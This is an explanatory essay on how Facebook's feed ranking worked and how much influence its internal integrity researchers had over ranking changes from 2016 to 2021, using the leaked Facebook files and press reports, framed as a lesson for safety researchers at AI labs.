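# How Much Say Internal Safety Researchers Had over Ranking at Social Media Companies, and What It Suggests for AI Labs

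## How feeds are ranked and who can change the ranking

Social media companies such as Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and Twitter show each user a feed, a list of posts that software selects and orders. The large companies also employ integrity teams, which measure and reduce harms on the platform such as misinformation, hate, spam and bullying. From 2016 on, some of these staff studied how the ordering of posts affected such harms and proposed changes to it. Other people decided whether to make the changes, many of which risked reducing the attention users gave the platform. AI companies now employ safety researchers in a comparable position, since their findings can be a reason not to release a product the company wants to sell. Most of what outsiders know about integrity work at social media companies concerns Facebook, because Frances Haugen, a former product manager there, disclosed a large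 set of its internal files in 2021. Facebook's parent company changed its name to Meta in October of that year.

### How a post gets its score

Until 2009 Facebook listed posts by time. It now ranks them, using a procedure its engineers described in a post (Facebook, 2021). The feed could show the average user more than 1,000 new posts a day. A lightweight model cuts these to about 500. Larger models then predict how likely the user is to like, comment on or share each remaining post, and the system combines these predictions into one score. A last pass adds variety, so that one video does not follow another. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, the system still cuts the posts to about 500 and gives each a single score, and its predictions now include how likely the user is to scroll past.

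The formula that turns the predictions into a score is the value model. In simplified form:

V = d × (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ)

Each p is the predicted probability of one action, such as a comment, and each w is the weight the company gives that action. The demotion factor d equals 1 for an ordinary post and less than 1 for a post that the company wants fewer people to see but does not remove. Facebook's engineers published the sum in brackets. The multiplier in front appears in a departing employee's note, which survives in the same leaked file as Facebook's *Political Influences on Content Policy*, a memo the employee posted in December 2020.

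An invented example shows how the parts interact. Suppose a like has weight 1, a comment 10 and a reshare 5.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Chance of a reshare | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's holiday photo | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.30 + 0.40 + 0.05 = 0.75 |
| An inflammatory article | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.10 + 1.20 + 0.40 = 1.70 |

The article ranks first, although the user is three times as likely to like the photo. If the integrity team halves the article's score, it falls to 0.85 and still ranks first. If the company also lowers the weight of a comment from 10 to 4, the article scores 0.98 before the demotion and 0.49 after it. The photo scores 0.51 and moves to the top.

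At Facebook, some posts had scores as high as a billion and stayed at the top of the feed even after the company cut their scores in half, according to Nieman Lab's 2021 summary of a Washington Post report on the leaked files. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," one employee wrote. An internal report from October 2019, quoted in Bloomberg's *Facebook Hobbled Team Tasked With Stemming Harmful Content*, found that even a 90% demotion could fail against posts that the ranking had amplified hundreds of times. Demotion can also do far more than its size suggests. In a simulated network in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, making users 10% less likely to see a post barely changed its reach, while making them 20% less likely to see it cut its reach tenfold. It is therefore hard to tell from the strength of a demotion alone how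 many people will see the post. Outsiders rarely know even the strength. Facebook has published a list of roughly three dozen types of post that it demotes, but the list doesn't give the size of the cuts, as the Benton Institute's *Facebook is starting to share more about what it demotes* points out.

Integrity staff who want to reduce a harm can ask for a demotion or for different weights. A demotion affects only posts that a classifier, a program trained to recognise a type of content, has flagged. New weights affect every post, including harmless ones, so they change the metrics the company uses to judge its whole product.

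Those figures mostly measure engagement, meaning anything users do on the platform from moment to moment. According to the Knight essay, companies use engagement because they have no good way to measure how much showing one post to one person contributes to what they want, which is revenue and users who keep coming back. But they can tell within seconds whether the person commented. YouTube therefore ranks by expected watch time, and Facebook by a weighted mix of interactions. Facebook chooses the weights, and says it sets them to match what users tell it in surveys about which interactions they find meaningful. KEYT reported that in the first half of 2018, Facebook valued a like at 1 point and a substantial comment at 30.

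### From a finding to a launch

A proposal usually begins with a finding, for instance that a certain signal pushes up misinformation. To show that a change would help, the team needs a measure of the harm. Facebook's standard measure is prevalence, the share of all views that go to harmful content of a given kind. Meta (2023), in written answers to questions US senators sent after an April 2021 hearing, put the prevalence of hate speech at about 0.02% in the third quarter of 2022. The published figure counts only content that breaks the company's rules, so it leaves out posts that make people angrier or less well informed without breaking a rule.

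The company then runs an A/B test, in which it gives the change to a random group of users and compares them with a group that did not get it. Krishna Gade, who managed News Feed engineering from 2016 to 2018, described the routine to Hao (2021), in *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation*. Teams tried each new model on a small fraction of users and measured likes, comments and shares. If engagement fell too much, they discarded the model. Integrity models, which caught rule-breaking content, faced the same test as models that ranked posts. Facebook's teams also tried to raise the share of people who had logged in on six of the previous seven days.

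Every test produces many figures. Teams try to improve some, called goal metrics, and set limits on how much a change may worsen others, called guardrail metrics. An undated ranking proposal from inside Facebook includes both kinds. Its drafters planned to judge the change by inflammatory content and misinformation, and also by "core growth metrics like MSI and Sessions". MSI stands for meaningful social interactions, Facebook's points system for comments, reshares and reactions, and sessions are the number of times users open the app.

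When the figures point in opposite directions, somebody has to set a rate of exchange. In the departing employee's note it is a single number, β, in a team goal of the form

engagement − β × prevalence

If both terms count percentage changes, a change that lowers engagement by 0.2% and prevalence by 5% passes when β is above 0.04 and fails when β is below. The researchers who ran the test cannot settle the value of β with more data, because it expresses how much engagement the company is willing to give up to reduce prevalence. The employee also suspected a flaw in how the company scored its tests. Facebook's value model had begun to penalise some of the engagement that came from further along a chain of sharing, but the employee believed that A/B tests still counted this engagement in full. An engineer who found a new way to promote the same clickbait would then have a successful experiment.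 A team that gets the formula changed can therefore lose the benefit if later launches are still judged by the old measure.

The proposed change then goes to a launch review, where the company approves, alters or refuses it. According to the December 2020 memo, significant launches in News Feed and recommendations went to reviewers from several departments, including Public Policy, which deals with governments. The employee wrote that Public Policy commonly vetoed launches that would hurt politically sensitive actors, citing a set of changes to group recommendations in July 2020. The written objection to those changes was that a visible drop in some publishers' traffic could bring accusations of political bias before the US election. Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, told Bloomberg that the team in charge of the platform's content rules also sought input from operations, engineering, human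 rights, civil rights, safety and communications. His statement does not address whether Public Policy's objections carried more weight than those of the other teams.

Meta also told the senators about an Integrity Review, in which staff from several departments check proposed changes against integrity criteria before launch. The company wrote that "many" changes go through this review, but did not say that reviewers could block one. Senator Chris Coons had asked how the company resolves tension between its main business metrics and its integrity metrics, and who makes those decisions. Meta replied that safety and security are "an important part of our assessment of overall app health" but did not say who makes the decisions.

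Disputes that reviewers cannot settle go up the management chain, which at Facebook ends with Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. The December 2020 memo describes this process for content rules, where senior executives, sometimes including Zuckerberg, routinely made the final decision on whether a prominent post had broken them.

### Where integrity staff sat and who set their goals

Facebook's Civic Integrity team began in 2018 as an offshoot of the product team that built election-day reminders. A former employee told Bloomberg that Zuckerberg agreed to create it but at first gave it no extra staff, so a small group divided its time between election tools and harmful political content. As the team grew, it had to explain how each proposed launch would likely affect growth and engagement. At the end of 2020 the company merged it into a larger group, Central Integrity.

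By the time Meta answered the Senate, Central Integrity was building detection technology, and other integrity teams worked inside the groups that run each app, where they advised app developers on "best practices". An embedded team hears of planned changes early, which is valuable, but it may share a boss with the engineers whose changes it wants to stop. On pay, Meta wrote that managers rate employees on many goals, including safety, engagement and the prevalence of objectionable content, and that an organisation that raised both engagement and problematic content would not count as successful. Meta's answer does not cover the harder and probably more common case, in which a team rejects a change that would reduce harm because it wants to protect its engagement figures.

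Executives also decided what such teams would work on. In 2018 Mike Schroepfer, the chief technology officer, asked Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had built much of Facebook's machine learning, to start a team on the societal impact of its algorithms. The team concentrated on bias against particular groups of users rather than on misinformation or polarization. Hao infers from interviews with current and former staff that the company chose this focus because work on bias helped to ward off regulation without hindering growth.

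### Advice, control of a metric and stop authority

Integrity staff can hold three kinds of power, which accounts of these disputes often confuse. The weakest is advice, where the team presents a finding that a product manager is free to ignore. Control of a metric is stronger. If other teams may not launch anything that raises prevalence past a limit, the people who define prevalence and set the limit constrain even launches they never hear about, until an executive relaxes the limit. The third is stop authority, the formal power to block or delay a launch.

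Risk assessors at Meta had to approve product updates, including changes to algorithms, before the updates could reach users, according to internal documents described in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025). Their reviews covered privacy and integrity, and employees traced the privacy reviews to a 2012 agreement between Facebook and the Federal Trade Commission, a US regulator. In 2025 Meta set out to automate up to 90% of the assessments and to let product teams decide in most cases whether a human should look. This suggests that management can withdraw authority it has granted through an internal process. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would audit them.

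The vetoes in the December 2020 memo show that Public Policy could in practice block a ranking change, and that integrity staff could not block Public Policy. The departing employee wanted a firewall between the two, like the one between a newspaper's editors and its business side, and another employee said Twitter already separated the two functions. One colleague found the argument persuasive but worried that following it "could hasten our own demise", since offended governments can ban, tax or break up a company.

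### Grading the outcome

Leverage here means how far a finding by integrity staff changed what the company shipped, since staff may win arguments in meetings without changing anything users see. The scale has six grades.

| Outcome | What the company did |
|---|---|
| Adopted | Shipped the change much as staff proposed it, with no end date |
| Adopted in part | Shipped it for some topics, countries or users only |
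| Weakened | Shipped it across the board, but with a smaller effect than staff proposed |
| Delayed | Shipped it long after staff had presented the evidence |
| Temporary | Shipped it and later withdrew it, as with a break-glass measure, a change prepared in advance for an emergency |
| Refused | Shipped nothing |

A proposal can receive two grades, for example if it was delayed and then weakened. A grade of "adopted" doesn't always show that the researchers had leverage. A company may act on a two-year-old finding because a newspaper has printed it, in which case the newspaper deserves much of the credit.

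### The limits of the evidence

The leaked files are a selection, because Haugen, who worked on the civic team, could copy only what she was able to open. In *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues put the total at more than 1,300 documents, some of which they have published with redactions. According to GIJN's *Introducing FBarchive*, a separate archive at Harvard holds more than 800 documents. Its editors removed the names of staff below top management, which often hides who made a decision. The files include presentations, research studies, discussion threads and strategy memos, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), and a complaint in a thread is much weaker evidence than the results of an experiment.

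Authors often did not see the final decision or all of the debate before it. The departing employee who criticised the penalty on sharing chains admitted they had not followed the discussion closely. Titles can also mislead. Several files are tagged "[LAUNCH]", which suggests a finished change, but *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) describes one of them as announcing an experiment and another as an internal test.

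Later accounts add their own slants. Lawyers on each side quote the documents that help their case, so a court filing is better evidence that a document exists than of what it meant. Company spokespeople tend to answer the general accusation without addressing the particular decision. Newspapers condense events. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You*, for example, accused the Washington Post of misinforming readers about how Facebook had weighted emoji reactions.

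Refused proposals also make news more often than accepted ones, so the known cases probably exaggerate how often companies said no. There is also an error in the other direction that nobody can measure, because ideas that researchers drop before any review leave no record of a refusal. Haugen said, as Bloomberg reported, that a data scientist might drop a long-term idea because it could not show results within three or six months.

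## Facebook's work on polarization and the process that vetted it, 2016–2018

In 2016 Monica Lee, a sociologist on Facebook's research staff, examined large German political groups on the platform and found extremist content thriving in more than a third of them. Most of the groups were private or secret, and a small set of hyperactive users had an outsized influence on them. Lee attributed 64% of all extremist group joins to Facebook's recommendation tools, mainly "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover". Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020) made the finding public in the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*. Other employees told them that the problem went beyond Germany and beyond groups.

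The 64% is the share of joins to extremist groups that came through a recommendation, and some of those users would have found the groups anyway. The Journal article gives no figure for harmless groups. If recommendations accounted for 64% of joins there too, the tools weren't favouring extremist groups in particular. But Lee's conclusion, "Our recommendation systems grow the problem", requires only that some of the users would not otherwise have joined.

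Facebook declined to tell the reporters what it had done about the finding. Guy Rosen, its vice president for integrity, responded to the article a day later. *Investments to Fight Polarization* (Rosen, 2020) lists added restrictions on which groups and pages Facebook recommends, but does not date them or link them to Lee's work. The outcome is "delayed" at best on the leverage scale.

### The first teams and their sponsor

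Before the US presidential election of November 2016, Facebook had staff who dealt with spam, data theft and misbehaving users, but it had no data on how fake news spread. Days after the vote, Zuckerberg called it "a crazy idea" that fake news had swung the result. BuzzFeed News then reported that hoaxes had drawn more engagement than real election news. Horwitz (2023) recounts in the book *Broken Code* that executives told News Feed's data scientists to check BuzzFeed's analysis. A day later, the data scientists reported that its numbers were slightly off but its conclusion was right. With Zuckerberg's approval, Adam Mosseri, the head of News Feed, assigned a team to measure the problem and look for remedies.

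Chris Cox, the chief product officer, was the executive most concerned about polarization. In 2015 he told a candidate for an executive job that it was the most important thing to work on. In 2017 and 2018 he championed new integrity teams in several parts of the company, as well as Common Ground, a task force with members from different departments. He also recruited Carlos Gomez Uribe, who had run Netflix's recommendation system, to lead the News Feed integrity team from January 2017.

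The integrity teams came to polarization indirectly, through their work to reduce fake news, spam, clickbait and fake accounts. They found that a small pool of hyperpartisan users produced a disproportionate share of the bad behaviour. In the United States, they also found more accounts and publishers on the far right than on the far left. So even a rule that didn't mention politics, such as a demotion for clickbait headlines, reduced the total reach of conservative content more than that of liberal content. Most of the later disputes involved this imbalance.

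The Common Ground team worked directly on polarization. Its data scientists found that some groups, often ones about hobbies, brought people of different backgrounds together constructively, while others seemed to encourage members to fight, spread falsehoods or demonise outsiders. The team chose to target the vilification of opponents, and decided that Facebook should not police opinions or stop conflict. "We're explicitly not going to build products that attempt to change people's beliefs," team members wrote in 2018.

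One proposal would have let moderators contain arguments that derailed a group. If two members of a parenting group fought about vaccinations, for example, the moderators could move the argument into a temporary subgroup or limit how often anyone posted on the topic. Another would have changed the recommendation algorithms to show users a wider range of groups than they would ordinarily come across. Benjamin Wofford, who profiled Kaplan for Wired, told Hendrix (2022) in *One Man's Outsized Influence on Facebook- and the World* that the team's slides also included plans to give users a more balanced mix of news. Wofford added that Facebook's researchers had found a correlation between Facebook use and affective polarization, which is hostility towards the other political side. The correlation doesn't show whether using Facebook makes people more hostile or hostile people use Facebook more.

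In a mid-2018 document, the task force warned that its proposals might lower engagement, called some of them "antigrowth" and wrote that they would require Facebook to "take a moral stance". That same year, a Facebook team told senior executives in a presentation that "our algorithms exploit the human brain's attraction to divisiveness". The team said that if the company did nothing, the algorithms would serve more and more divisive content to win users' attention and time. Horwitz and Seetharaman do not describe the experiments behind these claims, so the presentation is better evidence of what the team had concluded than of how large the effect was.

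Facebook shelved Common Ground in late summer 2018, after more than a year of work. It did so partly out of fear that the project's proposals would bring accusations of bias against conservatives, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Fox News. Joel Kaplan, the head of global public policy, raised that objection.

### How Kaplan gained a say over ranking

Kaplan had been a deputy chief of staff to President George W. Bush before joining Facebook in 2011. For years his department dealt with lobbying and with questions such as the platform's stance on gun sales, but its work changed during 2016. In May the technology site Gizmodo reported that contractors who ran Facebook's "Trending" list were suppressing conservative stories. An internal review did not substantiate the charge, but Facebook replaced the contractors with an algorithm, which then recommended a false story about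 a Fox News host.

In December 2016 an internal investigation called Project P, for propaganda, found dozens of pages that had spread false news before the election. Nearly all were run from abroad for money and leaned right. Kaplan objected that removing them all would "disproportionately affect conservatives", according to *How conservatives learned to wield power inside Facebook* (2020), a Washington Post investigation reprinted by the Anchorage Daily News. He asked for time to write guidelines the company could defend to its critics, including those on the right. Facebook quickly removed a few of the worst pages and left most of the others up.

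Wofford told Hendrix that Kaplan's power grew almost overnight after Donald Trump won. By the end of 2018, Kaplan had a say in whether some News Feed products launched, a decision that engineers and product teams had long made. Zuckerberg supported the arrangement. In April 2018, he had told Congress that concern about liberal bias at Facebook was fair because Silicon Valley "is an extremely left-leaning place".

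### The "Eat Your Veggies" review

Employees nicknamed the new vetting process "Eat Your Veggies". Engineering managers and the public policy, legal, marketing and public relations departments all had to approve every significant integrity change to ranking. Representatives discussed each proposal in meetings. If they could not agree, staff wrote up the different points of view and passed them to Zuckerberg, according to Lindsey Shepard, a former product-marketing director who helped set up the process.

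Many proposals never reached Zuckerberg. People familiar with the process told Horwitz and Seetharaman that disapproval from Kaplan's team or the communications department could end a project. This is compatible with Shepard's account if an objection ended a project unless someone senior was willing to escalate the dispute. In that case, Public Policy had something close to stop authority, and the integrity teams could only advise and rely on whatever support Cox could give them.

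Negative reviews by the policy team stopped a plan to build a classifier for hyperpolarized content. This probably mattered more than rejecting any single demotion, because Facebook can demote only what it can detect. The review also stopped a plan to suppress clickbait about politics more strongly than clickbait on other subjects. The objectors had a better case against this plan, since it would have held political publishers to a stricter standard than everyone else.

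Shepard defended the process by saying that overzealous engineers might let their politics influence the platform. Engineers used to autonomy "maybe over-rotated a bit" after the 2016 election, she said, and the meetings kept that in check. The Anchorage Daily News article reports that Facebook's employees had given $5,171 to Trump and $1.1 million to fundraising committees affiliated with Hillary Clinton, and that nearly half of the larger sum came from Cox and Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer. The donations don't show that anyone slanted a ranking change, but they gave Facebook some reason to want its engineers' changes reviewed.

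Kaplan said he had been trying to "instill some discipline, rigor and responsibility into the process" and to examine whether changes were effective and what unintended consequences they had. People who heard him at the time said he also called the efforts to make conversations more civil "paternalistic". Rosen presented the review as a response to critics, including some in the press, who had faulted technology companies for failing to foresee how people might misuse their products.

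However, the vetting was uneven. Staff had to show how an integrity change would affect publishers, but until late 2019 Facebook had no working automatic check on whether an experiment meant to increase growth also increased hate speech. Horwitz gave that date in an interview about the book *Broken Code* (Hendrix, 2023). Once the check was working, staff found that six months of growth work had been undoing their own improvements to ranking.

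If one side of politics shares more clickbait, a neutral rule against clickbait will affect that side more. The company can equalise the effect only by making the rule less neutral or weaker for everyone, and Kaplan's critics thought he was asking it to do this. Gomez Uribe also complained that executives judged integrity changes only by their effect on American politics. He accepted that his proposals affected conservatives more in the United States, but said the opposite was true in other countries.

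The same concern shaped at least one change that the integrity teams were not responsible for. In late 2017 Zuckerberg asked for a new News Feed ranking, which became known for emphasizing meaningful social interactions. Mother Jones (2020) reported, citing former employees, that tests of the first version showed it would take a "huge chunk" out of the reach of Breitbart, Gateway Pundit, the Daily Wire and the Daily Caller. Policy staff in Washington objected, and engineers produced a second version that hurt those sites less and progressive publishers more. Executives saw slides showing how much about a dozen named outlets were expected to gain or lose, and Zuckerberg signed off. Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, replied that the company "did not make changes with the intent of impacting individual publishers" and that many teams had reviewed the updates to make sure the rationale was clear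 and consistent.

Stone's statement is about intent and doesn't contradict the claim that executives knew what would happen to particular publishers. Mother Jones was one of the outlets on the slides, so it has an interest in the story. It reported a 37% fall in average traffic from Facebook between the six months before the change and the six months after. This figure doesn't isolate the effect of the redesign, because Facebook was cutting the amount of news in the feed at the same time.

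### Sparing Sharing

The best-documented case from these years is a proposal from Gomez Uribe's team to limit the influence of hyperactive users. Facebook's engagement metrics counted interactions rather than people, so a user who liked, shared or commented on 1,500 pieces of content had about a hundred times the influence of one who interacted with 15. Because Facebook used these metrics to decide what to recommend, a small group could shape what everyone else saw. A passage from Horwitz's book, reproduced in Goodreads' *Broken Code Quotes*, compares this to a democracy in which people can vote as often as they like.

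The hyperactive accounts were far more partisan than average and tended to favour edgier content. Some were on the platform for up to 20 hours a day, which suggested they were run by bots or by people working in shifts.

Within a few months of arriving, Gomez Uribe began pushing to reduce the weight given to hyperactive users. The team's proposal, Sparing Sharing, would reduce the spread of content that these users disproportionately favoured. Because it depended on who engaged with a post, nobody at Facebook would have to judge whether the post was true. It would most affect content popular with the far right and the far left, while users in the middle would gain influence. Gomez Uribe called it "the happy face", presumably after the curve of the effect's size against users' politics. Data scientists thought the change would also strengthen the platform against spam and campaigns like Russia's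 in 2016. Horwitz's book reports "integrity gains almost across the board", as quoted in *A Gumshoe Reporter's Revealing Behind-the-Scenes Look at Facebook* (Barrett, 2024).

Kaplan and other senior executives resisted. People familiar with his comments recalled Kaplan asking about a hypothetical Girl Scout troop whose members became super-sharers to promote their cookies, and why Facebook should thwart its most dedicated users. Kaplan later said he didn't remember the example but had worried about publishers with enthusiastic followings. According to Barrett's summary of the book, he also objected that the change would disproportionately affect conservative publishers and activists, because hyperactive conservatives far outnumbered hyperactive liberals. That is consistent with the happy face, because a rule that treats far-right and far-left super-sharers identically can still reduce the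 right's reach more in total if the right has more of them.

The Girl Scout objection is partly right, because activity alone doesn't distinguish an enthusiast from a spammer. But Sparing Sharing would not have silenced anyone. Without it, the most active users kept a hundredfold advantage over everyone else, which the objection does not justify.

The dispute went to Zuckerberg at a meeting in late 2017, where, by Horwitz's account, he listened to the pitch for ten minutes. He told the team to do it "but cut the weighting by 80%", and asked them not to bring him something like that again. These words come from people briefed on the meeting. Gomez Uribe confirmed to the Journal that he had advocated the proposal but declined to discuss his work in detail. Neither Horwitz and Seetharaman nor Barrett gives a figure for how much engagement the proposal was expected to lose, and the objections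 they report concern publishers and keen users.

To illustrate what such a cut leaves, using invented numbers, suppose a post popular with hyperactive users scores 1.00 and a post with a broader audience scores 0.70. The original proposal would have halved the first score to 0.50.

| Version | Reduction | Hyperactive users' favourite | Broad-audience post | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0% | 1.00 | 0.70 | Hyperactive users' favourite |
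| As proposed | 50% | 0.50 | 0.70 | Broad-audience post |
| Weighting cut by 80% | 10% | 0.90 | 0.70 | Hyperactive users' favourite |

The weakened version changes the order only where the two scores were already within 10% of each other. Reach can also respond very unevenly to small cuts, as it did in the Knight Institute's simulated network, so a fifth of the penalty may bring much less than a fifth of the benefit. Horwitz judges that at one-fifth strength Sparing Sharing "wasn't going to meaningfully change the platform". Facebook could still truthfully say that it had launched the measure. This is a clear case of "weakened" on the leverage scale. Zuckerberg's request not to see such proposals again may have mattered more than the 80% cut to the penalty, because the integrity teams could get past an objection from Public Policy only by appealing to him. Gomez Uribe left Facebook and the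 technology industry within the year.

### Partial wins and a change of priorities

Facebook adopted some proposals in reduced form. It began to promote news stories that drew engagement from a broad range of users, not just partisans. It also penalised publishers that repeatedly shared false news or sent readers to pages crammed with advertisements. Kaplan pointed out that he and other executives had approved some changes meant to improve civic discussion.

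Rosen also accused the Journal of ignoring critical facts. He wrote that the newspaper had built its case on "a couple of isolated initiatives we decided against", whereas the company's research had informed dozens of other changes, some of which reduced revenue. His examples include the fact-checking programme that Facebook started in December 2016, under which it demotes posts that outside checkers rate false, and reductions in clickbait and misleading links. These changes did affect ranking, and they are evidence against any claim that Facebook ignored its integrity staff. Other examples, such as new privacy settings and labels on political advertisements, have little to do with how the feed orders posts. Rosen did not discuss Sparing Sharing or the hyperpolarization classifier by name, and he gave no measurements of polarization before and after the changes.

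Facebook's direction changed after March 2018, when news reports revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. In September 2018 Facebook reorganised the News Feed team, and managers told employees that priorities were shifting "away from societal good to individual value". If users wanted to view or post hostile content about groups they disliked, Facebook would no longer suppress it unless it broke a specific rule. Much of what Common Ground and the integrity teams had proposed no longer had a justification, because most divisive posts break no rule.

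The same scandal also helped the integrity teams grow. Horwitz told Hendrix that bad publicity over Russian interference and Cambridge Analytica had damaged a survey measure of whether users thought Facebook cared about them, and that for a while the company gave integrity work a "blank check" for hiring. In 2020, Rosen said that more than 35,000 people were working on safety and security. But a growing headcount is a poor sign of influence, because Facebook was hiring more people to study its problems while narrowing what they could do about them through ranking.

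Cox left several months after the reorganisation, following disagreements over Zuckerberg's plan to move the company towards private encrypted messaging. Common Ground disbanded, and many senior members of the integrity teams left Facebook or moved to Instagram. People involved in the work told Horwitz and Seetharaman that those who stayed had lost their advocate among senior executives.

The main refusals came before Cox left, however, so his departure can't explain them. Zuckerberg weakened Sparing Sharing in 2017, and the company shelved Common Ground in the summer of 2018, while Cox was still chief product officer. Cox had lost most of the fights he joined over integrity ranking. But he could start projects, hire people like Gomez Uribe and get them a hearing with Zuckerberg, and after he left nobody of the same rank did this for them. Horwitz told Hendrix that integrity work on civic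 matters stalled for much of 2019. The loss of Cox's support and the company's new priorities would explain this equally well.

Kaplan's influence was more secure than the integrity teams' because his department had a fixed place in the review, whoever led it. The department still had that place when the departing Facebook employee wrote the December 2020 memo. The integrity teams had no fixed place in the reviews of other teams' launches and depended on an executive who could leave.

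## Facebook's interaction formula and the warnings about reshares, 2018–2021

The News Feed redesign that alarmed Facebook's policy staff in late 2017 reached users in January 2018. It was meant to increase "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), as measured by a points system. Over the next three years, integrity staff gathered evidence that the new ranking favoured angry and false posts, and they traced much of this to the way it rewarded reshares. Facebook accepted their remedy for some subjects and some countries, but Zuckerberg would not extend it to the whole feed if that reduced engagement.

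### Why Facebook changed the formula

Facebook publicly justified the change as good for its users' well-being. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018) announced that the feed would show more posts from friends and family, more posts that start conversations, and fewer posts from publishers and businesses. Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with one another. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

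The company also had a business reason, which it publicised less. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and users had been posting less about their own lives for years. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz cite leaked memos showing that staff feared people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether. One data scientist wrote in 2020 that the teams who studied the decline "never really figured out why metrics declined", although they suspected that professionally made video was crowding out ordinary users.

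The two motives are compatible. An employee in an internal training video spoke of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies, and said people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. But the business motive helps explain how Facebook chose the points. According to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, the team had little more than a month to decide how much a comment should count compared with a like. It surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also ran the numbers from experiments in which some posts got slightly more likes or comments than usual, to predict how many new posts the extra feedback would bring. The points therefore reflected what got people to post again as well as what they said they valued.

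In the surveys, people cared more about who interacted with them than about the type of interaction. Many put little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as an interaction between the sharer and the sharer's friends. Facebook nonetheless gave even a plain reshare five times the value of a like.

### The points, and how they differ from ranking weights

These were the main values for the first half of 2018:

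| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it contained at least five different "tokens", which are roughly words. "You should be ashamed of yourself" therefore earned 30 points, while a one-word "Congratulations!" did not. Facebook then multiplied the total by a number based on how close the two people were, which was 0.5 if they merely belonged to the same group and 0.3 if they were strangers.

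In a hypothetical example, only friends respond to a cousin's baby photo, with a multiplier of 1, and only strangers respond to an article accusing the town council of hiding crime figures.

| | Baby photo | Crime article |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 40 × 1 = 40 | 20 × 1 = 20 |
| Reaction emojis | 6 × 5 = 30 | 30 × 5 = 150 |
| Plain reshares | 0 | 20 × 5 = 100 |
| Significant comments | 5 × 30 = 150 | 25 × 30 = 750 |
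| Total before closeness | 220 | 1,020 |
| Total after closeness | 220 | 306 |

The discount for strangers removes most of the article's lead, but the article still counts as the more "meaningful" post. The result would be the same whether the 25 commenters were chatting or fighting. Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, told Metz that Facebook's research seemed limited because the leaked note did not mention asking users about the content of posts or comments.

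These points measured success, and people often confuse them with the weights that order the feed. Facebook added up the points after people had interacted, for instance to compare the two groups in an A/B test. Ranking happens before anyone has responded, so the value model has to use predicted interactions and its own weights. Facebook designed the ranking to raise the metric, which kept the two similar, but engineers could change one without the other. If an integrity team lowered the weight of reshares in the ranking while the metric still gave them full points, the change would look like a loss.

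The redesign worked by the company's own measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but Metz describes an internal note from November 2019 that lists time spent looking at the feed among the figures that rose during 2018.

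Facebook quickly adjusted the formula where it hurt growth. In April 2018, staff found that the emphasis on MSI was reducing daily use on Android phones in India. By the end of September, the company was using a "more balanced" mix of MSI and recommended video in 11 countries. It took much longer to act on warnings about the formula's effect on what people posted.

### Warnings from users, publishers and parties

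Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018 and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to a senior Facebook official that Facebook's ranking rewarded divisive material. A BuzzFeed post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race or attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it. BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals did poorly. Peretti wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

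BuzzFeed had an interest in the matter, since its traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of 2018. But when a Facebook analyst checked the complaint against the company's own data that November, links to BuzzFeed turned out to get more clicks when the comments beneath them were more negative. The analyst also looked at 13 other popular publishers and domains and found that the pattern extended well beyond BuzzFeed. This is a correlation, and an upsetting news story may attract both clicks and angry comments without either causing the other. It still meant that a publisher could gain by provoking its readers. The analyst wrote that the financial incentives created by Facebook's algorithms did not appear "aligned with our mission".

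Political parties described the same incentive. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported on conversations with parties in several European countries. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80% negative, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement and that they felt trapped. Some parties told Facebook they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

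The 80% figure is a party's estimate of its own behaviour, and a party that has become more negative has good reason to blame an algorithm. The Washington Post (2021) compared the complaints with public data analysed by Dominik Batorski, a founder of the analytics firm Sotrender. Before 2018, a mix of positive and negative posts by the major Polish parties had done well, but afterwards negative posts were more likely to get many shares. This supports the parties' claim that negative posts were rewarded, but it is less clear that the parties responded as they said they did. Civic Platform, the main opposition party, appeared to turn more negative in 2015, when it lost power, and the main page of the governing Law and Justice party became more positive after 2018. However, Batorski looked only at official pages, and much of the parties' online fighting happened elsewhere.

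An American study found that engagement with posts by local Republican groups rose sharply after the redesign, although local Democratic groups posted more often, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*. Facebook spokeswoman Dani Lever warned about a different ranking by engagement that such figures do not show how many people saw a post, but the company does not publish the figures that would settle this.

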